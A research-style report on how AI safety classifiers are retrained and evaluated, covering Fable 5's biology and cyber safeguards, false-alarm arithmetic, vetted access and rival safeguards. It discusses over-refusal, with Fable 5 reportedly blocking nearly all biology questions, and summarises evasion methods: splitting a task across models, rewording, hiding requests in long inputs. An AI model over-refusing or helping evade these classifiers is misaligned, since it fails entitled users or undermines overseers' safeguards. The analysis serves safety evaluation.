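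The new rule probably permits much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that behavior in June, then allowed something very similar on a more capable model less than three months later. This fits its claim that the bypass was harmless. The fix soon went out of date because Anthropic changed its mind about what to block, not because anyone had defeated the classifier.

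The change also reversed some of the harm to ordinary users. Anthropic says it expects significantly fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, and the launch version was already less strict than the version retrained in June. Part of the improvement comes from the rules, which may now allow a vulnerability search that they used to block. But the classifier also blocked significantly fewer purely defensive tasks, such as repairing known flaws and responding to a break-in. It still blocks more of these tasks than the safeguards on Opus 5 do, because Anthropic keeps a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

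Retraining did not noticeably reduce robustness. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 when tested against an updated version of Anthropic's automated attacker, which tries to get help with tasks such as ransomware and data theft. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used its own automated attacker to ask for harmful or dual-use information and got something useful for 2 of 200 questions. In this case, Anthropic reduced false alarms and kept about the same protection, but it doesn't explain how much of that came from new training data and how much from new thresholds.

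Trajectory Labs found a limitation that retraining may not fix. In about 74 hours of testing, its staff never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the classifiers blocked requests that stated the real aim. But in four sessions they obtained one by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces its rules allow and getting the critical steps from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do the same without help. If a future model's harmless-looking pieces were much more valuable, a classifier that judged each request correctly would still let them through.

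## Rewriting the biology rules to reduce false alarms in August 2026

Retraining in June made Fable 5's cyber classifier stricter, but the biology classifier needed to be less strict because it blocked almost every biology question at launch. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Of the fixes to models already in public use, this one follows the recipe most closely.

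### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. The company did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous requests from the many ordinary ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic instead released the model with a very broad classifier, so people could use it for everything except biology.

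The kind of attacker Anthropic was concerned about had also changed. Sharma and colleagues designed their prototype to stop a novice who needs a long series of correct answers. In August 2026, Anthropic also wrote about sophisticated actors who know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It cited the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judge that several states probably run active biological and chemical weapons programs. An expert in such a program may need only a few answers. Blocking nearly all biology would stop that person, but a defense focused on universal jailbreaks would do little.

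Anthropic made reducing false alarms a priority in 2025, and when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reported that they had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers. Fable 5 reversed that progress for people asking biology questions. Anthropic decided to block more because the model was more dangerous, and nothing suggests that it had become worse at building classifiers.

### What users met

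At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were stricter than it would like and that it aimed to reduce false positives later. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the AI testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, ran Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests, before the launch. The model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly in science.

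Both results can be right because the two companies asked different questions. Fallbacks also made it unclear which model the testers were grading. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers towards Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

Ordinary users had no such choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the classifiers and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. The blocking became a running joke, and even after the August update one observer joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

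In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog, an anonymous biologist objected that safeguards like Fable 5's would stop people asking about undergraduate coursework and their own health. The biologist also warned that strong public claims about biological risk could lead governments to impose rules that slow the search for new treatments. The biologist is plainly hostile to Anthropic, and the warning about regulation is speculative, but coursework and health questions are the kinds of request that Anthropic later set out to allow.

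By August, blocked biology questions went to Opus 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, which handled them at launch. Anthropic also tells users that editing a message before trying again often helps. This helps people with innocent questions, but it suggests that the classifiers respond to wording as well as meaning, which an attacker can also exploit by rewording a message.

A fallback can also cause problems for scientists by changing the model in the middle of an analysis. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses. Without that record, a colleague trying to reproduce a result from Fable may not know that Opus produced part of it.

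### How Anthropic rewrote the rules

Anthropic first spent several weeks rewriting the constitution's rules for separating blocked content from allowed content, and describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. Anthropic then developed new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier on that data, and checked that it still responded to harmful and dual-use research.

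Suppose the old rules blocked any question about how bacteria resist antibiotics. With a detailed exception, the new rules might allow a patient to ask why a prescription failed and a student to ask how resistance spreads through a hospital, but still block a request to make a strain resistant.

Experts help here because the people who write the rules may not know what doctors and patients ask. In June the developer could start from a reported technique, but false alarms are scattered across thousands of everyday subjects, and someone has to recognize that a blocked question is routine in a clinic.

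After the update, Fable 5 could help far more often with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give health professionals more support with clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic says it based the new training data on the constitution, a step missing from its description of the cyber classifier. It doesn't say whether a language model wrote the examples, as one did in the original recipe. In 2025, Anthropic guessed that more harmless biology examples would reduce false alarms. In August 2026, it tested that guess by trying something very similar on a much larger problem, and far more harmless questions got through.

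### What the 85% measures

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. But in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These are different claims. Suppose the launch classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, 800 of them harmless elementary questions and 200 professional research. Cutting the elementary blocks by 85% would leave 120. With the 200 research requests still blocked, the total would be 320, a drop of only 68%. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true only if nearly all the requests blocked at launch were elementary. That is plausible, because many more people ask about a rash than about virology. Either way, readers can infer almost nothing from the figure about how the change affected professional biologists.

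Total fallbacks must also have fallen by less than 85%, because the update did not change the cyber classifier. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, for example, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would have reduced the total by about 43%.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, for either version of the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% cut in blocks doesn't show how many harmful requests it still catches. Suppose the launch version blocked 10,000 biology requests, 100 of them from people seeking something dangerous. The new version would block 1,500, and the cut would be 85% whether those included all 100 dangerous requests or only 60.

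The rewritten classifier may miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the blocking boundary moving closer to dual-use content. This reduces the safety margin, so a dangerous request needs less disguise to get through. Each new exception also gives attackers an idea for a disguise, such as presenting a forbidden question as a lab result that needs interpreting. The announcement doesn't mention any attempt to jailbreak the rewritten classifier.

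On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on well-chosen harmless examples were harder to beat at the same rate of false alarms. If the new data had that effect, the classifier could have a smaller margin and still miss no more than before. Anthropic says the new version is better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, but raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. The rewrite clearly helped users, but its effect on safety is unknown because Anthropic hasn't reported how the two versions compare when they block the same share of harmless requests.

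Anthropic reduced the blocks again with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early testing, biology blocks fell by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1, cyber blocks by about 60%, and all blocks together by about 55%. If biology and cybersecurity accounted for nearly all the blocks, biology made up about a quarter of them on Fable 5.1, since a quarter of 40 plus three-quarters of 60 is 55.

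Fable 5.1 used the August biology safeguards, so the two cuts can be combined. An 85% cut leaves 15% of the original blocks, and a further 40% cut leaves 9%. This is a rough estimate, because the two tests may have covered different users and products. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and they still block most biology research.

### Why most flags are false alarms

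Even a very good classifier's flags will mostly be mistakes if dangerous requests are rare enough. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of traffic in December 2025, or 500 of every million exchanges. If ten of those million were harmful and the classifier caught all ten, the other 490 flags, or 98%, would be mistakes. The number ten is invented, since nobody outside the company knows the real one, but if 100 were harmful and all were caught, 80% of the flags would still be mistakes.

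The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. If biology made up 1% of traffic and all 500 flags fell on it, the classifier would block 5% of the 10,000 biology exchanges, a hundred times the overall rate. A biologist who sends 20 messages a day would be blocked about once a day, while most other users would never be blocked.

Suppose a repair cuts the 500 flags by 85%, to 75, and the classifier still catches the ten harmful exchanges. The biologist would be blocked about once a week, a great improvement, but 65 of the 75 flags, or about 87%, would still be mistakes. For even half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only ten exchanges in a million.

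These calculations count a block as mistaken if the person meant no harm, whereas Anthropic counts it as a false positive if the content falls outside the constitution's restrictions. Those restrictions cover dual-use research, so when a vaccine researcher's question is sent to Opus 5, Anthropic counts that as a correct block. Its false-positive rate could therefore fall to zero without allowing any more biologists to use Fable for research.

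### Why better examples cannot settle dual-use requests

Anthropic gives two examples to show that legitimate medicine can involve the same steps as making something dangerous. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

If a vaccine researcher and an attacker use the same words to ask how to grow a virus, a classifier that reads only those words must give both requests the same score. More training data can improve the classifier's estimate of how often such a question comes from an attacker, but it can't help the classifier tell the two people apart.

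The developer then has to decide what to do with a request that is probably harmless. Let *p* be the probability that the person is dangerous, and let *C* be how many times worse it is to help an attacker than to block a legitimate user. Answering has an expected cost of *pC*, and blocking has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is the better choice when

$$pC>1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+C}$$

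If helping an attacker is 10,000 times worse than blocking a harmless request, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from an attacker. So if 1 in 5,000 people who ask about growing a certain virus is an attacker, the developer should block all 5,000, even though 4,999 of them mean no harm. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that blocking the attacker prevents the harm.

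Training data can improve the estimate of *p*, but people have to choose *C*. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and its critics is about that choice. Anthropic thinks misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so it sets *C* enormously high. Someone who thinks an attacker would learn little from the model, or would fail in the laboratory anyway, would choose a much smaller number and allow far more research. Fallback also makes it reasonable to block more, because a mistaken block does less harm when the user still gets an answer from Opus 5.

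Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models includes five real cases of this ambiguity. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company found working scientists, whom it did not name, using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned their accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, but said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* also stresses that the company doesn't know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen.

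*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, notes that the report met with some skepticism. Outsiders can't check the cases without knowing who was involved or what they asked, and Anthropic says the cases don't show that anyone would use the models' abilities to make a weapon, so they are weak evidence that Claude's users include people who want to make bioweapons.

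They are much better evidence about the limits of training. Anthropic's investigators presumably saw far more than a single exchange, and they still couldn't establish what the scientists intended. Whoever labels a training example has less to go on, so the label can record whether the constitution permits an answer but not whether the person asking is dangerous.

### Verified access for life scientists

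Anthropic often can't tell from the text of a request whether the user is dangerous, so it has begun to check who is asking. This vetting lowers *p* in the formula. If only 1 in 100,000 approved researchers were dangerous, the developer in the example could answer their question about growing a virus, even though it should block the same question from the general public.

Anthropic had planned something like this from the start. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported in June that selected researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, is more cautious. Members can use Mythos and some Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place.

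On September 1, Anthropic said it had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. A few days earlier, in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic had offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but a subscription alone doesn't give access to Mythos. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

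Some researchers could benefit greatly. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and outside laboratories tested the designs. Nearly half of them worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic describes as typical. An unverified scientist could not have used Fable 5.1 for this work because it passed molecular design requests to Opus.

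However, lighter safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. In a protein-design test reported on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. So a biologist who can use only Opus may lose little on this kind of task, if Opus's safeguards allow the work.

Verified users pay the same per-token price as Fable 5.2 users, but they have to apply and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A drug company may not want another company to store its unpublished research. Anthropic is testing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible members of the separate program for cybersecurity professionals can keep an existing zero-data-retention arrangement. Anthropic's page doesn't list this exception for life scientists.

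Formal vetting also tends to favor people at established institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which assesses them on criteria including biosafety and security controls. A student or independent researcher may have a good reason to ask about virology but no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic has built a biology laboratory and has said it will run drug programs, so it has its own interest in whom it admits, and other drug developers have good reason to want to know how it decides.

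The September cases also show a weakness of vetting. The people whose accounts Anthropic banned were working scientists, so some of them might have passed a check. Vetting makes users easier to hold responsible and probably lowers the share who are dangerous, but an approved researcher can still misuse the model. Anthropic therefore also monitors use across many requests, which can reveal a worrying pattern that no single request would.

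## Similar safeguards at other developers

Anthropic ran almost every version of the recipe described so far, and its staff may know things they have never written down. If the procedure is reusable, other developers should be able to make it work too. The best evidence would be another team succeeding with the published method. Success with a similar method that a team developed independently would be weaker evidence, and a safeguard that only resembles Anthropic's would be hardly any evidence that the recipe is reusable.

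### What Anthropic withheld

Sharma and colleagues left out certain details of their method "to preserve system security". They published the chemical-weapons constitution, the loss function and a list of tips, but Anthropic has not released the training data, the full set of prompts that produced it or the trained classifiers. Withholding these is reasonable, since a large collection of detailed answers about nerve agents would itself be dangerous, and attackers with a copy of the classifier could privately test as many disguised requests as they liked.

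Other developers may also lack a helpful-only model. Without one, they have to ask ordinary models to write or translate forbidden requests, and those models sometimes refuse.

These gaps make any replication hard to interpret. Another team's classifier might perform badly because of a missing detail. Good performance would show that the general procedure works, but it would not confirm that Anthropic's classifiers are as robust as the company reports, because the other team would have used different rules, data and tests.

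### A direct reuse on open models

The clearest case of direct reuse is *HaloGuard 1.0*, a pair of classifiers that Astroware AI released in July 2026. Its developers drew on Anthropic's method and believe these are the first openly available classifiers of this kind. They trained two small open Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, to check prompts but not answers.

Their constitution covers far more subjects than Anthropic's. It has 29 files on forbidden subjects, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each forbidden subcategory, the developers listed the words it shares with innocent requests and the innocent requests most easily confused with it. For example, an arsonist and a fire investigator might both ask about accelerants. A language model then wrote each harmful request together with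 a similar harmless one. The data set has about 1.26 million prompts, roughly two-thirds of them harmless.

Training the smaller classifier took eight hours on two H100 graphics processors, and the larger one took 31. Most of the difficulties came from the data. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin scripts as suspicious. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Also, when a model refused, in Swahili, to translate a harmful request, a filter that looked for English refusals let the reply into the data labeled as harmless.

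Sharma and colleagues had already explained that developers could avoid both problems by altering harmless examples too and filtering out refusals. So developers can easily misapply a written recipe even when the relevant advice is public. Other problems were new. In a small trial with Amharic, a model that checked translations rejected 29 of the 30 translations that were accurate on manual review, and the developers switched this check off for three African languages.

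The team also changed the recipe by giving the generating model real prompts to imitate, some from the training portions of public benchmarks, because generated prompts tend to be tidier than real ones.

On seven benchmarks, the smaller classifier had an average F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The best other open classifier in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 87. HaloGuard's lead was largest on ToxicChat and WildGuard. Its training data included imitations of prompts from the training portions of those two benchmarks, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with their style. But it also led by about six points on an OpenAI benchmark that the developers don't list as a source of prompts.

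The smaller classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers give two different false-alarm rates for the larger one, 3.5% and 4.7%, so it is unclear whether the extra size helped. They reviewed 1,420 failures and concluded that most apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. However, they judged the labels by their own constitution, so some of those labels may reflect a different definition of harm rather than a mistake.

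These scores are good for a general-purpose filter, and they show that a small team can follow the recipe using publicly available models. But the tests used fixed sets of prompts, so the scores are little evidence that anyone else has built a classifier that can withstand determined attackers.

### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI guards against biological misuse with a system much like Anthropic's cascade. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two stages that check all traffic of ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. A fast topic classifier flags text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged text to a part of a written taxonomy, if any fits.

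The taxonomy separates three kinds of content: help with making weapons, such as evading the checks on DNA orders; detailed help that could be used for either medicine or weapons; and general scientific explanations. The monitors check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, and in testing it caught 96%. About a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology, but those texts only went on to the second stage. In its own test, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it was supposed to catch, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

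The two stages faced different tests, so multiplying their catch rates, which gives about 80%, does not produce the system's real catch rate. For the reasoning model, OpenAI chose borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and biology experts labeled them by hand. The model probably catches a larger share of ordinary attempts. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cautions that sophisticated users may well have more success than such figures suggest.

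Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. The institute had help that a real attacker would lack, including OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven. Its procedure for fixing vulnerabilities includes updating the policy and deciding whether a model needs retraining, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses failures to revise its rules.

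The training data seems quite different, though. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its first-stage biology classifiers are like those in its Moderation API, a public content-filtering service. OpenAI develops such classifiers by manually collecting thousands of safe and unsafe examples. It trained the second-stage model, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI may also generate some examples from written rules, but it doesn't mention doing so.

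OpenAI's monitors therefore only resemble the classifiers the recipe produces. Their design supports using a first stage that needs little compute and a second that needs more, especially since OpenAI described its version before Cunningham and colleagues published theirs. But the monitors are not evidence that generating data from a constitution works outside Anthropic.

OpenAI appears to have kept the design for later models. The *GPT-5 System Card* puts the thinking version of GPT-5 in the same biological risk category as ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI lists GPT-5 among the systems that Safety Reasoner helps protect. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series, with new safeguards for cybersecurity.

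### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's design also partly matches Anthropic's, but the company gets its training data differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes trained to spot prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The paper cites Anthropic's work on probes, so Google DeepMind did not arrive at the idea independently.

Cybersecurity experts chose and labeled the short attack prompts and similar-looking harmless requests, such as requests to review code for security flaws. The team added ordinary user traffic with personal details removed. It also used a language model to generate conversations that begin innocently and either turn malicious or stay harmless, but it doesn't describe generating them from a constitution.

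Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a short request in a huge body of code. A probe that averages its scores over the whole input will almost certainly miss it. If a 100-token request scores 10 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. In the researchers' tests, an averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. A probe that learned to weight important tokens more heavily still missed 88%.

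Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem, but then any of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. For further testing, the researchers chose a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although the team had trained it only on short inputs. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

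The probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as natural-sounding stories, compared with 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a classifier with only written instructions, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

They also built a cascade in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors overall than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though these results are highly uncertain. Google has since applied lessons from this work to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Like OpenAI's monitors, the cascade shows that a layered design can work with other training data. But its second stage needed no special training, which raises the question of whether developers need to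 train classifiers.

### Reading the rules at run time

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that work the same way as Safety Reasoner. A developer gives the model a written policy and the text to check. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict.

Suppose a gaming forum bans all discussion of cheating and later decides to allow discussion but not instructions. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderator can edit one paragraph of the policy, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples and another round of training. OpenAI reports that it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Judging by Anthropic's 2025 retraining test, that advantage may be only a few hours, and a developer should still test the new policy.

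OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested models on classifying items under several policies at once, and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, the much larger GPT-5-thinking 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The scoring rule is part of why these scores look poor. If there were five policies per item and mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy.

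OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It recommends reading the policy at run time when rules change quickly, when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a developer has too few examples. A shortage of examples matters less with the constitution-trained recipe, because a developer can generate them from the same written policy.

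Reasoning about every message is also slow. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on four A100 graphics processors. Each request took about 8 seconds and 199 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting, 22 seconds at the middle setting, and 63 seconds and 1,600 tokens at the highest. Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier with 8 billion parameters, took 0.8 seconds. The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard hardly changed between the lowest and middle settings, and dropped sharply at the highest.

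To save computing power, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to select which texts Safety Reasoner checks. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

### Which approach is more accurate

Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that their trained classifiers beat a larger model given only instructions, but gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to beat because OpenAI trained it specifically to apply written policies. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) compared gpt-oss-safeguard with small models they had trained on examples generated from written rules.

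Of the methods described here, theirs comes closest to an independent discovery of the recipe. They knew of Anthropic's classifiers, but grouped them with methods that mix generated and collected examples, and based their own method on other research. A language model takes a written rule and a few unlabeled examples, lists ways cases can differ, and writes difficult cases with a chosen label. Another model argues for that label to a panel of model judges. A case enters the training set only if all the judges agree, and the first model can use their objections to rewrite a rejected case.

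For instance, one rule required a customer-service agent to redirect a user who asked the same question three times. The generator wrote a conversation meant to comply, in which a gambler asked whether adding bets to a combined wager raised the payout and then whether it lowered the payout. One judge treated the second question as a rewording of the first, so the generator replaced part of the conversation with a clearly different question.

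The table gives the percentage of human-made test cases that each model classified correctly. Mazza and Levi trained the first two models on generated data, while gpt-oss-safeguard received the rule at run time.

| Task | Trained Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Trained GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling repeated messages | 92 | 96 | 89 |
| Protecting employees' locations | 80 | 87 | 77 |
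| Checking research plans | 87 | 93 | 87 |
| Health-advice rules | 79 | 89 | 75 |

Training made a large difference. Before training, GPT-4.1-nano classified only 52% of the repeated-message cases correctly. GPT-5-mini, a general model that was also given only the rules, came within two points of the trained GPT-4.1-nano on the first three tasks and fell well behind only on health, so the advantage of training may shrink as general models improve. Each task had only 112 to 200 human-made cases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

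Kazemi Rad and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested models on policies from subjects they had kept out of their own training data. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 86.7, while three trained classifiers with fixed rules scored between 71 and 78. But those classifiers had no training on the new policies, whereas Mazza and Levi trained a model for each rule. The two results are consistent if a trained classifier does better on rules it has learned, and a model that reads policies does better on rules new to both.

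For weapons, where the rules change slowly and a missed request could cause serious harm, this favors training a classifier. However, neither comparison involved people trying to get past the safeguards. A model that follows written instructions may also be vulnerable to attacks that put instructions in the text it is checking.

OpenAI tested something close to this when it used the models as ordinary chatbots. A user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its standing instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51% of tests, compared with 64% for the model it was made from. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the models as chatbots, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would behave as classifiers. Trained classifiers have weaknesses too, but it would be risky to replace one with a model like this without first paying people to attack it.

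Developers can also combine the two approaches. Kazemi Rad and colleagues took prompts from public safety datasets, had language models write policies and verdicts with reasons, and trained a small model on the results. The model reads policies at run time. Without writing out its reasoning, it had an F1 of 86.6 on new policies, almost the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, and took about a third of the time. The test policies came from the same process as the training data, which probably raised its score. Still, developers who prefer to apply rules at run time may also find generated training examples useful.

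## The cost of running the recipe again

A developer can change a classifier's rules in minutes if the classifier reads them at run time. Training a classifier on generated examples instead makes sense in the long run only if the developer can afford to retrain it whenever the rules, the attacks or the protected model change. No developer has published the full cost of this retraining. The table lists what Anthropic has published about its own runs.

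| Run | Harm | Protected model | Classifier trained from | Kept | Replaced | Time taken | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First run | First run | Unpublished | $95,000 paid to testers |
| Improved CBRN version, January 2025 | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Forbidden side of the rules | Data, weights, thresholds | Unpublished | Unpublished |
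| Chemical weapons, January 2025 | Chemical | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-classifier design | Rules, data, weights, thresholds | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Opus 4 launch, May 2025 | Biological | Claude Opus 4 | Unpublished | Data-generation method | Rules, weights | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Nuclear classifier, August 2025 (method uncertain) | Nuclear | Claude models | Unpublished | Unpublished | Rules | A year of expert testing before the rules; the rest unpublished | Unpublished |
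| Exchange classifier, published 2026 | CBRN | Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Input classifier, in a new role | Output classifier | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Cascade, published 2026 | CBRN | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller internal model | Data-generation method | Weights, thresholds, serving design | Unpublished | Rewards up to $35,000; total unpublished |
| Probe with external classifier, December 2025 | CBRN | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5; Claude Haiku 4.5 | Data-generation method | First-stage classifier, thresholds | Unpublished | Rewards up to $35,000; total unpublished |
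| Cyber repair, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Claude Fable 5 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Weights | About two weeks | Unpublished |
| Biology rewrite, August 2026 | Biological | Claude Fable 5 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Rules, data, weights | Several weeks | Unpublished |

No row includes the cost of staff or computing. The two repairs to Fable 5 took weeks, but neither period was spent on retraining alone. During the two weeks of the cyber repair, Anthropic also reviewed the Amazon report with the government and other partners.

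*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells security products, updates a small safety classifier for its customers. The steps are similar to those of the constitution-based recipe, although Sangfor doesn't use a constitution. Staff describe a new attack or harmful subject and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training examples from that description, and the company retrains the classifier.

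A typical round takes 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm and describe the threat, 5 to generate the examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train. Two of the six rounds in the study needed about 8 more hours of training. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the automated steps take hours. Anthropic's repairs took weeks, so most of that time probably went on other things.

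### What takes experts and what machines can do

Writing the rules is the hardest step to speed up, as the nuclear indicators and the biology rewrite showed. Sangfor's two hours cover the much narrower job of describing one threat that has already got through. Deciding which of thousands of ordinary medical questions to allow takes far longer.

Machines can generate most of the data. Over two months, Sangfor faced 15 threats and closed 14 of them without help from its staff. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The language models wrote poor examples in it, and after two failed rounds the company gave the problem to its staff.

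Models can also generate attacks to train on. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continuously against an attack generator that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, but that figure doesn't include false alarms. Machine-generated attacks had also made Anthropic's training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers noisier.

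Training is probably the cheapest step. Six hours on Sangfor's eight H100 processors is 48 processor-hours, which would cost $144 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Anthropic's classifiers may well be larger, but Anthropic retrained one in 30 to 40 minutes during its 2025 test. Setting thresholds is also cheap, because a computer can save each classifier's scores and try every pair of thresholds on them. People still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

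Attack testing needs skilled people. The prototype's bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, because a bounty pays for results rather than time. Hiring professionals for the same hours at an assumed $200 an hour would cost about $944,000. The best attackers are also scarce, and a bounty may fail to reach them, as the cascade's did.

Some staff costs continue between reruns. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. It had doubled the cyber safeguards staff before launch by moving people from other teams, which took them off other work.

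Users have to put up with false alarms until the next revision. They had Fable 5 with its original biology classifier for about 40 days, not counting the suspension. The stricter cyber classifier arrived on July 1, and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic expected to raise fewer false alarms, came two months later.

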